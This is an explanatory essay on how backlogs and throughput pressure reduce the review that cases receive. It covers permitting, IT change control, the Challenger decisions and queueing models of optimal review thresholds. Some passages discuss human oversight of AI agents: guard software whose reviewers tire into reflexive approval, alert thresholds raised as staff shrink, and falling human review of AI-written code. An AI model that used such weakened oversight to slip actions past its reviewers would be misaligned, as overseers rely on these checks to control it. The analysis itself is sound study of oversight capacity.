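# How backlogs and throughput pressure lower the level of review that cases receive

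## Review tiers and the ways cases move down them

A review tier is a class of cases that get the same amount of checking before they go ahead. Banks, permitting agencies, appeals courts and software companies take in more cases than their experts can examine closely, so they sort the cases, usually by risk, and give the riskiest ones the fullest review. The rest get a lighter check, or a quick confirmation that they belong in a lower tier.

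Tiered review depends on staff placing each case by its risk. A long queue gives them another reason to place a case low, because lower-tier cases take less of their time. People who study and run such systems disagree about how often staff do this and how much harm follows. Some hold that backlogs make risk classification less reliable, so that dangerous cases pass with little checking. Others argue that a reviewer with a long queue ought to check less, since every hour spent on one case delays all the others. Still others think organisations put too many cases in the top tier, and that backlogs only make them correct this later than they should have.

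### Why organisations sort cases by risk

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* that no inspectorate can visit everyone. Inspectors who run out of time end up selecting whom to visit, even if they never planned to. The OECD calls this "arbitrary selectivity" and wants regulators to replace it with "meaningful selectivity", where risk determines who gets a visit. It defines risk as the likelihood of a bad event combined with the severity of its consequences, so a shop that is almost certain to break a trivial rule is not a high risk.

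*Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how regulators build such a system. Officials state their objectives and decide how much risk they will tolerate. They then assess the danger inherent in a firm's business, adjust for the quality of its management and its compliance record, and turn the result into a score or rank. Some regulators use three classes, like traffic lights, while the UK's Financial Services Authority used fifteen. Regulators are meant to allocate inspectors' time according to these ranks, but they do not always do so.

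Every step involves judgement. Black and Baldwin note that a number can hide the hesitation of the official who assigned it, and that a regulator's tolerance for risk often depends on what politicians, the press and the public will accept. People disagree about where a case belongs even when they have no queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on software that pauses an AI agent's risky actions until a person approves them, reports a test in which several people labelled 125 such actions by hand. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some cases that seem to have been moved down a tier will reflect ordinary disagreement of this kind.

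### Terms

The examples below come mostly from an invented office that pays its staff's expenses.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Review tier | A class of cases that all receive the same amount of checking before they go ahead | All claims under £50, which the office pays on a receipt alone |
| Scrutiny tier | A tier that sets how much checking a case gets; a higher one is slower | Claims over £500 need a director's signature and take two weeks |
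| Priority tier | A tier that sets how soon a case is served; a higher one is faster | A vet sees the dog hit by a car before the cat due for a vaccination |
| Tier boundary | The rule, score or judgement that separates one tier from the next | The £50 line |
| Downgrade | Placing a case in a tier with less review than the written criteria call for, or than it would have received before | A clerk pays a £70 claim on a receipt alone |
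| Boundary drift | A lasting move of the tier boundary that nobody decided on and justified openly | By spring the clerks pay everything up to £80 on a receipt, while the handbook still gives £50 |
| Fast route | An emergency, expedited or pre-approved path that skips or shortens normal review | A "travelling today" box that releases the money at once |
| Case mix | The make-up of incoming cases; if it changes, tier shares change without any drift | The firm hires fifty people who claim only bus fares, and the share of claims over £50 drops |
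| Reference set | A fixed collection of past cases, classified again at intervals to see whether the answers have changed | Every January the clerks sort the same forty old claims |
| Below-threshold testing | Full review of a sample of cases that the rules had cleared without it | An auditor investigates one in every hundred claims under £50 |

### Scrutiny tiers and priority tiers

Hospitals and permitting offices both use the term "levels", but with opposite effects on waiting time. In 94% of American emergency departments, a triage nurse sorts arriving patients from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, using the method in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). These levels are priority tiers. Staff treat the most acute patients first, so a patient in a high tier waits less.

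The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they build, fund or permit. The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) describes three levels of review. The lightest, a categorical exclusion, covers types of action that normally have no significant effect, and takes days or weeks. The middle level, an environmental assessment, has a statutory limit of one year. The fullest is an environmental impact statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) cites a government estimate that categorical exclusions account for over 95% of all NEPA analyses.

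Scrutiny tiers are therefore more vulnerable than triage levels to being lowered when queues grow. A patient in a crowded waiting room benefits from a higher level and will press for one, while staff who have no free beds have a reason to assign a lower one. The Emergency Nurses Association writes that crowding has tended to lower the levels assigned. In an approval process, a lower tier benefits both the applicant, because it is faster, and the reviewer, because it is less work. The people who would suffer from a bad decision, such as those living downstream of a project, usually have no part in choosing the tier.

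Some incentives push cases into higher tiers. An interview in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* notes that each division of a regulator tends to argue that its own field is high risk, because high risk attracts resources, and that officials classify cautiously because they fear something going wrong on their watch. Both incentives can fill a top tier well before any backlog appears.

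Many corporate IT departments sort changes to their systems into standard, normal and emergency changes, following widely used guidance called ITIL. In the version described in *Change types* (2024), documentation from ServiceNow, a large vendor of software for managing these changes, a normal change needs two levels of approval, including one from a change advisory board. A standard change is routine and low-risk, follows a documented procedure and needs no fresh approval. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, skips group and peer review and goes straight to the board's approval group. Labeling a change an emergency thus both raises its priority and lowers its scrutiny, which gives an engineer facing a slow approval queue two reasons to use the label. The only barrier is the definition of an emergency, which requires that a service has failed or is about to.

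### Five ways the level of review can fall

The simplest way for a case to move down is for someone to place it in a lower tier than the criteria call for, as when a clerk pays a £70 claim on a receipt although the criteria require a fuller check. The file records only the tier the case received, so detecting the downgrade requires a second person to classify the case. Careful people disagree about borderline cases, so one mismatch proves little. Repeated mismatches in the same direction, on cases that staff used to place higher, are better evidence.

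An organisation can also change the written rule, which leaves the best record because anyone can compare the old and new text. On 3 April 2026 the US Department of Agriculture finalised a rule that merged seven of its agencies' NEPA procedures into one, and the Forest Service says this cut the volume of regulation by 66%. An agency can also openly widen the lightest tier by adopting exclusions that another agency has established, which the law allows and guidance from the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ, 2026) describes. The record of a change does not always include evidence for it. An agency creating an exclusion has traditionally had to show from past cases that the category normally does no significant harm, and to invite public comment. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can write an exclusion directly into statute without meeting that standard,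 and that the exclusion may stay in force even if significant effects follow.

The share of cases that take the fast route can grow without any change in the rules. Each emergency change or pre-approved project may look defensible by itself, so the shift appears only in the totals. The organisation usually has those totals, because each case is labelled, but outsiders may see little of them. FEMA's *Categorical Exclusions*, a training page from the US disaster agency, notes that using an exclusion requires no additional public notice. A change in the mix of cases can also raise the share, even if each kind of case gets the same review as before. For example, a hospital that replaces its old servers may have more routine changes to make and no more risky ones.

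Where software scores each case, someone has to choose the threshold score at which a human gets an alert, and can adjust it to the staff available. Suppose a monitoring program watches 10,000 actions a day, nearly all harmless, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers receive about 100 false alarms a day. If they have time for only 60, the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as sound practice because the threshold should reflect how many alerts people can handle, and *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a cost model to derive a threshold that rises with congestion. But the threshold then depends on staffing as well as danger. If a team raises it after a hiring freeze, some actions that a person would have reviewed last month go unreviewed. The software's settings may record the new threshold and the date it changed, but not the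 reason unless someone wrote it down.

Lastly, a case can nominally stay in the same tier while its review gets shallower. *Oversight Has a Capacity* opens with two hypothetical guard programs, one that sends its human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. Both reviewers officially have the same job, but the paper argues that reviewers tire and that each additional request pushes them towards approving by reflex, so a guard that escalates more can catch less.

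Tier statistics do not show this kind of fall, so staff have to look at traces of the work itself and interpret them carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it joins the main program. Among those written without detectable AI help, the share that got at least one formal review from another person held at roughly 80%. Human comments per thousand lines changed fell for every type of pull request. This is consistent with shallower review, but comments per line would also fall if the changes had grown longer.

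### What a queue does to a fixed tier

A hypothetical approval office shows why a review tier cannot stay as it is when volume grows faster than staff. The office receives 1,000 cases a day, and its criteria place 10% of them, or 100 cases, in the top tier. Its reviewers can fully review 110 cases a day, so they keep up and have capacity for ten more.

Volume then doubles, so the same criteria send 200 cases a day to the top tier, which has places for 110, and the backlog grows by 90 a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output in fields where errors are costly, gives the rule for any such queue: the next period's backlog is the present backlog plus arriving review work minus capacity, and never less than zero. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, gives the average wait as the number of cases waiting divided by the number finished per day. After ten working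 days, 900 cases are waiting and a new arrival faces a delay of about eight days. After thirty, 2,700 are waiting and the delay is over 24 days.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If volume returns to normal after those first ten days, the reviewers have spare capacity for only ten old cases a day, so clearing all 900 takes ninety working days.

If the higher volume is permanent, the process is stable only on certain conditions:

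- The top tier falls below 5.5% of cases, which is 110 out of 2,000. With an unchanged case mix, some 90 of the 200 cases that meet the criteria each day would have to go elsewhere, or 45% of them.
- The office adds reviewers. Keeping 10% of cases in the top tier takes more than 200 places a day, an increase of over 80%.
- The office refuses intake. At 10% and 110 places it can accept fewer than 1,100 cases a day, and must turn away more than 900.

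A less visible way to keep up with demand is to shorten each review. If a full review takes half an hour, 110 reviews a day take 55 hours of work. Spread over 200 cases, those 55 hours allow 16.5 minutes per case. No backlog forms and the top tier still holds 10% of cases, but each review is 45% shorter.

A change in case mix can produce the same figures without any downgrading. Suppose only ten of the additional 1,000 cases meet the criteria for full review. The top tier then receives 110 of 2,000 cases, or 5.5%. A fall in the top tier's share from 10% to 5.5% is therefore not enough to tell whether cases were downgraded or the case mix changed.

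*Flow-by-Flow* shows that capping each reviewer's caseload protects the quality of each review but lets the backlog grow without limit. To bound the backlog, the organisation must also regulate admission, for instance by raising the cost of submitting a case when the queue is long. A side path for exceptional cases also has limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many people use it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government on groups of AI agents, advises organisations to set a maximum load in advance for each reviewer and each risk tier. When the load exceeds that maximum, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers, all of which leave the tier boundary unchanged. The report also recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, which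 sets the boundary openly and before the queue forms.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a real case close to the invented surge, at a mid-sized software firm that told its engineers to double their output with AI tools. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, as automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period the firm also began sending some changes through a fast route of AI review and automatic approval. The firm measured success by merged pull requests per engineer, which reflected the higher output but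 not the change in review. Engineers did not later reverse changes at a higher rate, so the study found no sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that such measures miss slower damage and that one well-funded company is a favourable case.

### Backlog and the other pressures

A growing queue is one of several pressures that can lower a tier, and they are easy to confuse because they often arrive together.

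A backlog consists of cases waiting for reviewers who are busy with other cases. The pressure it creates should rise and fall with the length of the queue, and adding reviewers relieves it.

A statutory deadline can put pressure on an office that has no backlog. If one environmental assessment needs fourteen months of fieldwork, the one-year limit is a problem even if the office has no other cases. Missing the deadline can also hurt the agency's reputation, because the federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, require the head of a lead agency to report to Congress each year on every assessment or impact statement that missed its deadline and explain why. An official who doubts that a full review will finish in time has a reason to look for a lighter one that fits the case.

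Competition creates pressure for faster review even when reviewers have no backlog, because a company that takes a week to approve a product loses sales to one that takes a day. An internal target, such as the software firm's order to double output, also rewards speed, and it adds to the backlog by raising the number of cases.

Political instruction comes from outside the review process and can usually be tied to a specific date. An exclusion that Congress writes into law lowers the review tier for a whole category of projects on the day it takes effect, regardless of the agency's backlog.

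Baldwin and Black's *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* (2016) draws on interviews with British regulators and groups the influences on risk priorities into officials' ways of thinking about risk, operational constraints such as resources, and political and reputational pressure. Backlogs fall under operational constraints. Ways of thinking are not pressure in the sense used here, but they matter because an agency may lower a tier after coming to believe that the danger is small. The influences can also conflict. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency at first ranked the risks from septic tanks on operational grounds, but in 2012 and 2013 concerns about political accountability overrode that ranking.

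## The case that backlogs erode risk classification

People who argue that backlogs erode risk classification usually blame workload rather than careless staff. In their account, conscientious reviewers receive more cases than they can examine, adopt shortcuts to keep up, and gradually come to treat those shortcuts as proper practice. Dangerous cases can then receive less review without anyone deciding that they should. Part of this argument comes from studies of overloaded offices, and the rest comes from research on accidents, which offers an explanation of how small departures from procedure add up.

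### Delay gets noticed and harm does not

Staff notice delays every day. Applicants call about their cases, a manager counts the queue on Fridays, and each late file has a reviewer's name on it. Harm from too little review is rare and may take years to appear, and by then several other people have handled the case. In an expenses office, a clerk who holds a £70 claim for a fuller check hears from the claimant the next morning. If the clerk pays a false claim on the receipt alone, an auditor may find it two years later or never.

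*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes managers making this sort of comparison at NASA. Vaughan, a sociologist, spent years on the records of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 when rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket joint. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights without costing NASA anything. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because when they failed, the booster sank and NASA lost an expensive piece of equipment.

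The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen turned this imbalance into a general model in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). In his model, people work within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work stops being safe. Workers look for easier ways to do things, and managers press for cheaper ones. Together, these pressures push practice away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Day-to-day practice varies a little at random, but the steady pressure turns this variation into what he calls a "migration" towards the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

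Rasmussen had competition and cost-cutting in mind, but a backlog would create pressure from both tired reviewers and managers who want a shorter queue.

### How staff cope with too many cases

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) describes teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over them. Their caseloads are typically too large for them to do all that their agencies officially require. Lipsky reports that one court disposed of 72% of its cases in a minute or less each, and that lawyers for the poor who represented 80 to 100 clients might be actively working on a dozen.

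Lipsky found that such workers cope in three ways. They develop routines that limit demand and stretch their time, they lower their standard for what the job requires, and they change how they see clients so that the gap between the ideal and the practice troubles them less. The second matters most for risk tiers. A reviewer who comes to believe that a type of case never needed much checking does not see placing it in a low tier as a downgrade, and will not report it as one.

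Lipsky argues that these routines "effectively become the public policies" that staff carry out, whatever the legislature wrote. He compares two legal aid offices in the same city. One officially accepts only emergencies, while the other accepts everyone but its lawyers informally work on the neediest clients. Both end up serving the same people, but only the first has a written rule that an outsider could find.

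The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel describes the same coping more neutrally in *The ETTO Principle*, whose title abbreviates "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off". He writes that people and organisations constantly trade time spent preparing and checking against time spent doing. They favour efficiency when output is the main concern and thoroughness when safety is. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* lists some of the phrases that Hollnagel considers signs of the trade-off, such as "It looks fine" and "It normally works".

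Choosing a review tier is itself work that staff can do thoroughly or quickly. A clerk may have to read a claim closely to discover that it needs a director's signature. When the queue is long, the clerk has less time to read each claim and is more likely to miss the detail that would have sent it to the director.

### What 500 uneventful cases tell an office

Experience could correct a bad habit if the consequences appeared quickly, but an office can wrongly lower the review level of many cases without seeing any harm. Suppose that one in 1,000 wrongly lowered cases causes harm, and that an office wrongly lowers 500 cases a year, or two every working day. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them causes harm is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

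Suppose that each downgrade saves half an hour and that each harm takes 1,000 hours to put right. The office saves 250 hours a year. It can expect one harm every two years on average, so it spends an average of 500 hours a year putting harms right, twice what it saves. But it saves time every year, and in most years no harm occurs. If staff trace only half of the harms back to the tier decision, the chance of a year with no apparent harm rises to 78%.

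A year without harm should do little to reassure a careful manager. A manager who began the year thinking it equally likely that the lowered cases were harmless or that one in 1,000 did damage should, after 500 cases without harm, be only about 62% confident that they were harmless. If one in 1,000 did damage, the chance of seeing no harm would fall to 5% only after about 3,000 cases, which would take six years at this pace. Few managers do this calculation, and staff may change several times in six years.

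The argument depends on the harm being rare. If one in 100 cases moved to a lower tier caused harm, the chance of 500 clean cases would be below 1%, and the office would soon learn its mistake. Rasmussen makes a similar distinction: a company can manage frequent small injuries by counting them, but a nuclear plant has to rely on calculated risks because its operators cannot wait for enough meltdowns to learn from experience. Erosion of the tiers should therefore be worst where bad decisions cause harm rarely, late or far from the office that made them.

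Good safeguards can make the problem harder to see. Rasmussen notes that when several independent protections guard against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect. A lightly reviewed building plan may do no damage because a site inspector catches the fault. The planning office concludes that light review is enough, while the inspectors may be shortening their visits because they trust the planning office. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each made savings that looked reasonable from their own position, and none of them could see how the savings combined.

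### From precedent to rule

When a case is downgraded and nothing goes wrong, people also judge the next case differently. Vaughan reconstructed NASA's decisions about the booster joints from 1977 to 1985 and found a repeated sequence. Engineers noticed damage after a flight, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging later damage. She calls this process the normalisation of deviance, and its result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

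The people involved were following the rules. In 1985 NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which required an additional review before each flight. The project manager then waived it before every remaining launch that year. Vaughan found that a waiver was a formal, signed document that NASA issued after the additional review had taken place, so a compliance audit would have found the paperwork in order. She had chosen the case as an example of misconduct and at first, like the presidential commission that investigated the accident, took the waivers for rule-breaking. Strictly speaking this was no downgrade, because the boosters kept their additional review, but the reviewers had come to tolerate more damage.

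NASA's pre-launch reviews also lost information as they moved up the organisation. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same risk assessment had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the doubts. Senior reviewers in other organisations may miss doubts in the same way if they see only a summary written at a lower level.

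A precedent becomes a rule when people stop seeing it as an exception. A clerk who joins the expenses office after its £50 limit has crept up learns the new figure from colleagues and may never open the handbook. Snook, a US Army officer, calls this "practical drift", meaning "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He uses the term in *Friendly Fire*, his book on the two American helicopters that American fighter pilots shot down over northern Iraq in 1994. Sometimes the written procedure is later changed to match the practice. In a harmless example from Lipsky, police officers used to overlook residents who opened fire hydrants on hot days, and then police departments began handing out spray caps.

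Lipsky gives several reasons why easing a caseload may not restore the old practice. The reduction may be too small to matter. A teacher whose class shrinks from thirty to twenty-five, for example, will probably keep discipline in the same way. Attitudes formed under pressure also outlast it, because workers come to rely on their routines and discount evidence against them. And the queue may not stay short. Lipsky compares public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until the journey to New York took as long as before. Similarly, an agency that hires reviewers to clear a backlog may attract more applications.

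### The trouble with evidence from disasters

Much of the evidence for drift comes from accidents, which is a serious weakness because the cases were selected for their outcomes. Rasmussen relies on court reports about Chernobyl, Zeebrugge and the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, and Snook studied one shootdown. Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a similar decision process before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. That is some evidence that the pattern recurs, but Columbia was also selected because of an accident. People cite the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in the same way.

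An investigator who works backwards from an explosion will nearly always find a deadline, a tight budget and a relaxed procedure, because nearly every workplace has them. Rasmussen himself writes that people practically never follow rules exactly, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. Commissions don't investigate the offices that relaxed the same procedures and came to no harm. A theory that fits every accident this easily is little help in predicting which organisation will have the next one.

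Vaughan's findings show how misleading hindsight can be. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the engineers' charts for the boosters, and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in the charts for other parts of the shuttle. Engineers had also given more than 700 parts the same rating as the boosters for the consequences of failure. A reader in 1985 could not have used the phrase or the rating to identify the part that would fail. The warnings about the seals were also mixed at the time, because a flight with damage might be followed by a repair and then several flights without any.

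Vaughan treats schedule pressure as only part of the explanation for the Challenger disaster. One booster manager did describe an overload much like a backlog, saying that as the launch rate kept rising, "we were just getting buried under all this stuff". But Vaughan rejects the commission's picture of managers who knowingly gambled to stay on schedule. She argues that the disaster took three things together: the precedents, a professional culture that treated compromise between cost and safety as normal, and an organisation that kept the seriousness of the problem hidden from its own reviewers. On that reading, a backlog alone would not be enough to cause a disaster.

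*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. The modellers built in the pressures he proposed, so the result shows that his account is coherent but is not evidence that real offices behave this way.

The objection applies less to Lipsky because he wrote about ordinary days in ordinary offices. But his evidence is limited because he picked examples to illustrate what many public services have in common, and he warns readers that they will think of exceptions. He also argues that habits formed under overload persist, though he does not follow any one office before, during and after a backlog.

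Hollnagel also objects to studying only failures, but this leads him to a less gloomy view of shortcuts, since the ones that occasionally end badly also get the work done on every other day. If everyone tried to be thorough, he writes, productivity would collapse and safety would not necessarily improve. He would insist on thoroughness at particular points where a mistake is known to matter, such as the handover between two parts of a system. His principle supports the claim that pressure for output reduces checking, but gives much less support to the claim that this reduction gradually leads to disaster.

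### Two claims that anyone could check

A defender of the erosion view can answer the hindsight objection by predicting what should happen on ordinary days. If the view is right, the tier a case receives depends on the queue at that moment. A claim that arrives when 300 are waiting is more likely to go into a lower tier than an identical claim that arrives at an empty desk, whereas staff who sorted by risk alone would put both in the same tier. Claims of that sort should also stay in the lower tier after the queue clears. Both predictions can be tested without an accident, and cases that ended well count as much as cases that ended badly.

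Changes in review tiers over time can help distinguish a temporary trade-off from lasting drift. If tiers fall when the queue is long and recover afterwards, the office has traded thoroughness for efficiency under pressure, as Hollnagel describes, but its boundary between tiers has not drifted. If tiers fall and stay down, that fits the pattern described by Vaughan and Snook. A fall that begins when there is no queue suggests some other pressure, such as a deadline or an instruction from above. If the tiers never change, the view that backlogs erode risk classification is wrong about that office.

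If staff keep assigning cases to low tiers after an office's first winter backlog, there will be no link between queue length and tier the next winter. Someone who looked only at the second year would conclude that backlogs have no effect. The comparison has to include the first surge and a quiet period long enough for staff to return to their old habits, and it has to account for changes in case mix.

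Lipsky says that caseload pressure can shape behaviour without the two rising and falling together. Defenders of the claim that backlogs erode risk classification could use this to explain away any result in which the tiers failed to follow the queue, so the claim is only worth testing if they say beforehand how large a surge, and how long a lull, would count. Even if a tier fell as the backlog grew and then stayed down, that would show only that the backlog had moved the boundary. Whether the new boundary is worse depends on whether the extra review had been worth the wait.

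## The case for reviewing less when the queue is long

Some operations researchers, who study how to run services with limited staff, argue that a sensible reviewer should check less when the queue is long. An extra check in a quiet office takes only the reviewer's time, but when forty files are waiting, it also delays forty applicants, so it has to prevent more harm to be worth doing.

### Testing while others wait

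*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models a service provider who must identify the type of each arriving customer. The provider can run a series of tests, but they are imperfect, so each result only shifts the provider's belief. After any test, the provider can decide on the customer's type or test again while everyone else waits.

Alizamir and colleagues found that a provider should keep testing as long as their belief about a customer stays within a certain interval. They showed that, under certain conditions, this interval should shrink as congestion grows and as the provider completes more tests on the same customer. For example, on a quiet evening, a nurse on a telephone advice line might keep asking questions while she puts the chance that a caller needs a hospital between 10% and 70%. On a busy evening, she might stop as soon as it falls below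 20% or rises above 50%.

Congestion also makes it matter how common each type is among all customers (the base rate). The interval should be narrower when the types are hard to tell apart from the start, probably because such customers would each need many tests. The provider should sometimes decide against the test results. If nine in ten callers with a symptom are well and a single weak test points to illness, the caller is probably still well, and a nurse with a long queue may have to decide without another test. Neither result holds without congestion.

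*Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers* (Wang, Debo and colleagues, 2010) models advice lines whose managers choose both the number of staff and the depth of questioning, while callers decide whether to ring based on the accuracy and wait they expect. In *Speed–Quality Trade-Offs in a Dynamic Model*, a monopoly's working speed in one period affects demand in the next, so hurried work can lose it customers. A permitting office gets little of this feedback because its applicants cannot go elsewhere.

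### Putting the queue into the threshold

A simple version of the argument needs only a little queueing theory. Suppose an office reviews some cases and lets the rest go ahead. It should review a case if

p·d·H > c + w·μ/(μ−λ)²

where:

- p is the chance that the case causes harm if nobody reviews it
- d is the chance that a review catches the problem
- H is the cost of the harm
- c is the direct cost of a review
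- w is the cost of keeping one case waiting for a day
- μ is the number of cases the reviewers can handle per day
- λ is the number of cases sent to them per day, which must be below μ.

The left side is the average harm that a review prevents. The right side is the reviewer's time plus the cost of the delay that one more case creates. The delay cost comes from treating the reviewers as a single server, with random arrivals and review times (Poisson arrivals and exponential service times). The average number of cases in the office, including the one under review, is then λ/(μ−λ). Each case costs w per day, so the daily waiting cost is w·λ/(μ−λ). This cost rises with λ at the rate w·μ/(μ−λ)², which is the last term in the condition.

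Part of that delay is the new case's own time in the office, which averages 1/(μ−λ) days. The rest, λ/(μ−λ)², is the delay it adds to other cases.

Suppose the office can review 100 cases a day, a day's wait costs $100, a review costs $50 and catches 80% of problems, and a harm costs $100,000. The threshold is the value of p that makes the two sides equal.

| Cases sent to review per day | Total delay from one more case | Cost of that delay | Threshold chance of harm |
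|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 days | $4 | 0.07% |
| 80 | 0.25 days | $25 | 0.09% |
| 90 | 1 day | $100 | 0.19% |
| 95 | 4 days | $400 | 0.56% |
| 99 | 100 days | $10,000 | 12.6% |

The threshold barely changes between 50 and 80 cases a day, then rises sixfold between 80 and 95. At 95 cases a day, a new case waits only a fifth of a day but adds 3.8 days to the combined wait of the others, so a reviewer who looks at one file at a time will not notice most of the delay.

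The figures depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* uses the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, in which waiting time grows with both the average length of the work and its variability. If every review in the example took the same time, one more case at a load of 95 would add about two days of delay instead of four, and the threshold would be 0.31%. Arrivals that cluster around deadlines have the opposite effect.

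### Solving for the threshold and the load together

In the table, the number of cases sent to review is fixed, but the office controls that number through the threshold. Raising the threshold sends fewer cases to review, which shortens the queue. This reduces the harm from delay, so the right threshold becomes lower.

Suppose 75 cases on a normal day have a chance of harm above 0.1%, and this number halves each time the threshold doubles, so about 37 have a chance above 0.2%. The office in the example would then settle at a threshold of 0.094% and review 80 cases a day.

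If volume doubles while the case mix stays the same, the old threshold sends 160 cases a day to reviewers who can handle 100, and the queue grows without limit. A manager might respond by switching to the table's 0.56% threshold for a heavily loaded office. But only 27 cases a day exceed 0.56%, so most of the reviewers' time goes unused. The cost of delay then drops to about $2 a case, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.065%, which would send 231 cases a day to review. A manager who kept adjusting the threshold this way would alternate between leaving reviewers idle and overloading them.

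The threshold and the load are consistent at a threshold of about 0.17% and a load of 89 reviews a day. About 71 cases a day that would have been reviewed before the surge now go ahead without review. Reviewing them would have prevented about one harm every two weeks. In the model, keeping the queue short with a fixed number of staff means allowing these harms.

In *Queue & AI*, the mathematicians Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo solve a similar problem for people who check AI-generated drafts. They find that more than one threshold can be consistent with the load it produces. Some solutions have short queues and careful review, while others have long queues and a high threshold. They report the least congested solution because a lightly loaded team would arrive there, but their model does not show which solution a team would reach after a surge.

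### What more detailed models add

Bartolucci and Vivo's model also lets reviewers choose how long to spend on each draft, and each additional minute of checking catches fewer errors than the last. The best review time therefore falls as congestion grows, even for drafts that still get a review. If an hour of checking removes about 86% of errors, doubling the penalty for congestion takes about 21 minutes off every review longer than that. Shorter reviews in a tier under load could therefore be a sign of erosion or the result of a sound calculation.

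In one example from Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the arrival rate stays constant but high-risk drafts become more common. Riskier drafts need more checking and create more repair work, so reviewers' time becomes scarcer and the risk threshold for review rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then pass more intermediate-risk drafts unchecked, even though more drafts deserve a look. Bartolucci and Vivo expect this to matter because busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often bring harder cases too.

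In Wang and Rachev's *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a program scores each case and either decides it automatically or sends it to a person. They show that the best policy is a cut-off score that depends on the number of cases waiting at that moment, instead of on the average load, and that never falls as the queue grows. In their words, "optimal quality standards are not absolute but relative to available capacity". One step of their proof treats the lower of two convex curves as convex, which is not true in general, but the property they need is a standard result in queueing theory.

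They also ask what should happen when the program becomes less reliable, so that the same score means more danger than before. Each automatic decision is then riskier, which favours a lower cut-off, but the office can also expect more work for its reviewers in future, which favours saving their time. If the first effect is larger, the office should lower the cut-off even though the queue will lengthen.

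Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, applied similar reasoning to social media platforms. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts each. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts a person sees. Lykouris and Weng point out that under fixed thresholds the queue overflows when too many borderline posts arrive, and when too few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds. They propose sending a post to review only if the loss this would avoid exceeds an estimate of the delay it would cause, based on the number of similar posts already waiting.

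The proposals have theoretical support, but most of the evidence that they work comes from simulations in which the designers set the costs. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory experiment in which people responded to congestion less than the theory recommends. They stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and gathering information had little downside, and they did not cut testing enough when it was long, so they ended up both less accurate and slower than they could have been. Their excess testing under load is some evidence against the view that backlogs erode classification, though a laboratory experiment cannot show what happens after months of overload.

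### Where the argument breaks down

The formula requires a value for H, which often nobody knows. The threshold is inversely proportional to H, so an office that underestimates the harm by a factor of ten sets its threshold ten times too high. In the example, this error matters more than the increase in congestion from 80 to 95 cases a day. If the possible harm has no upper bound, the expected benefit of a review can outweigh any delay, and an office following the formula would review everything.

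Wang and Rachev avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the expected cost of errors among cases that no person sees. This puts a ceiling on the threshold, however long the queue gets. The ceiling also creates a minimum workload for the reviewers. If this workload exceeds their capacity on average over good and bad periods, no threshold works, because either the queue grows indefinitely or the office breaks the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.1%, the example office would have to review 150 cases a day after volume doubled, but it can review only 100. Wang and Rachev advise managers in this position to stop adjusting thresholds and either hire reviewers or turn cases away.

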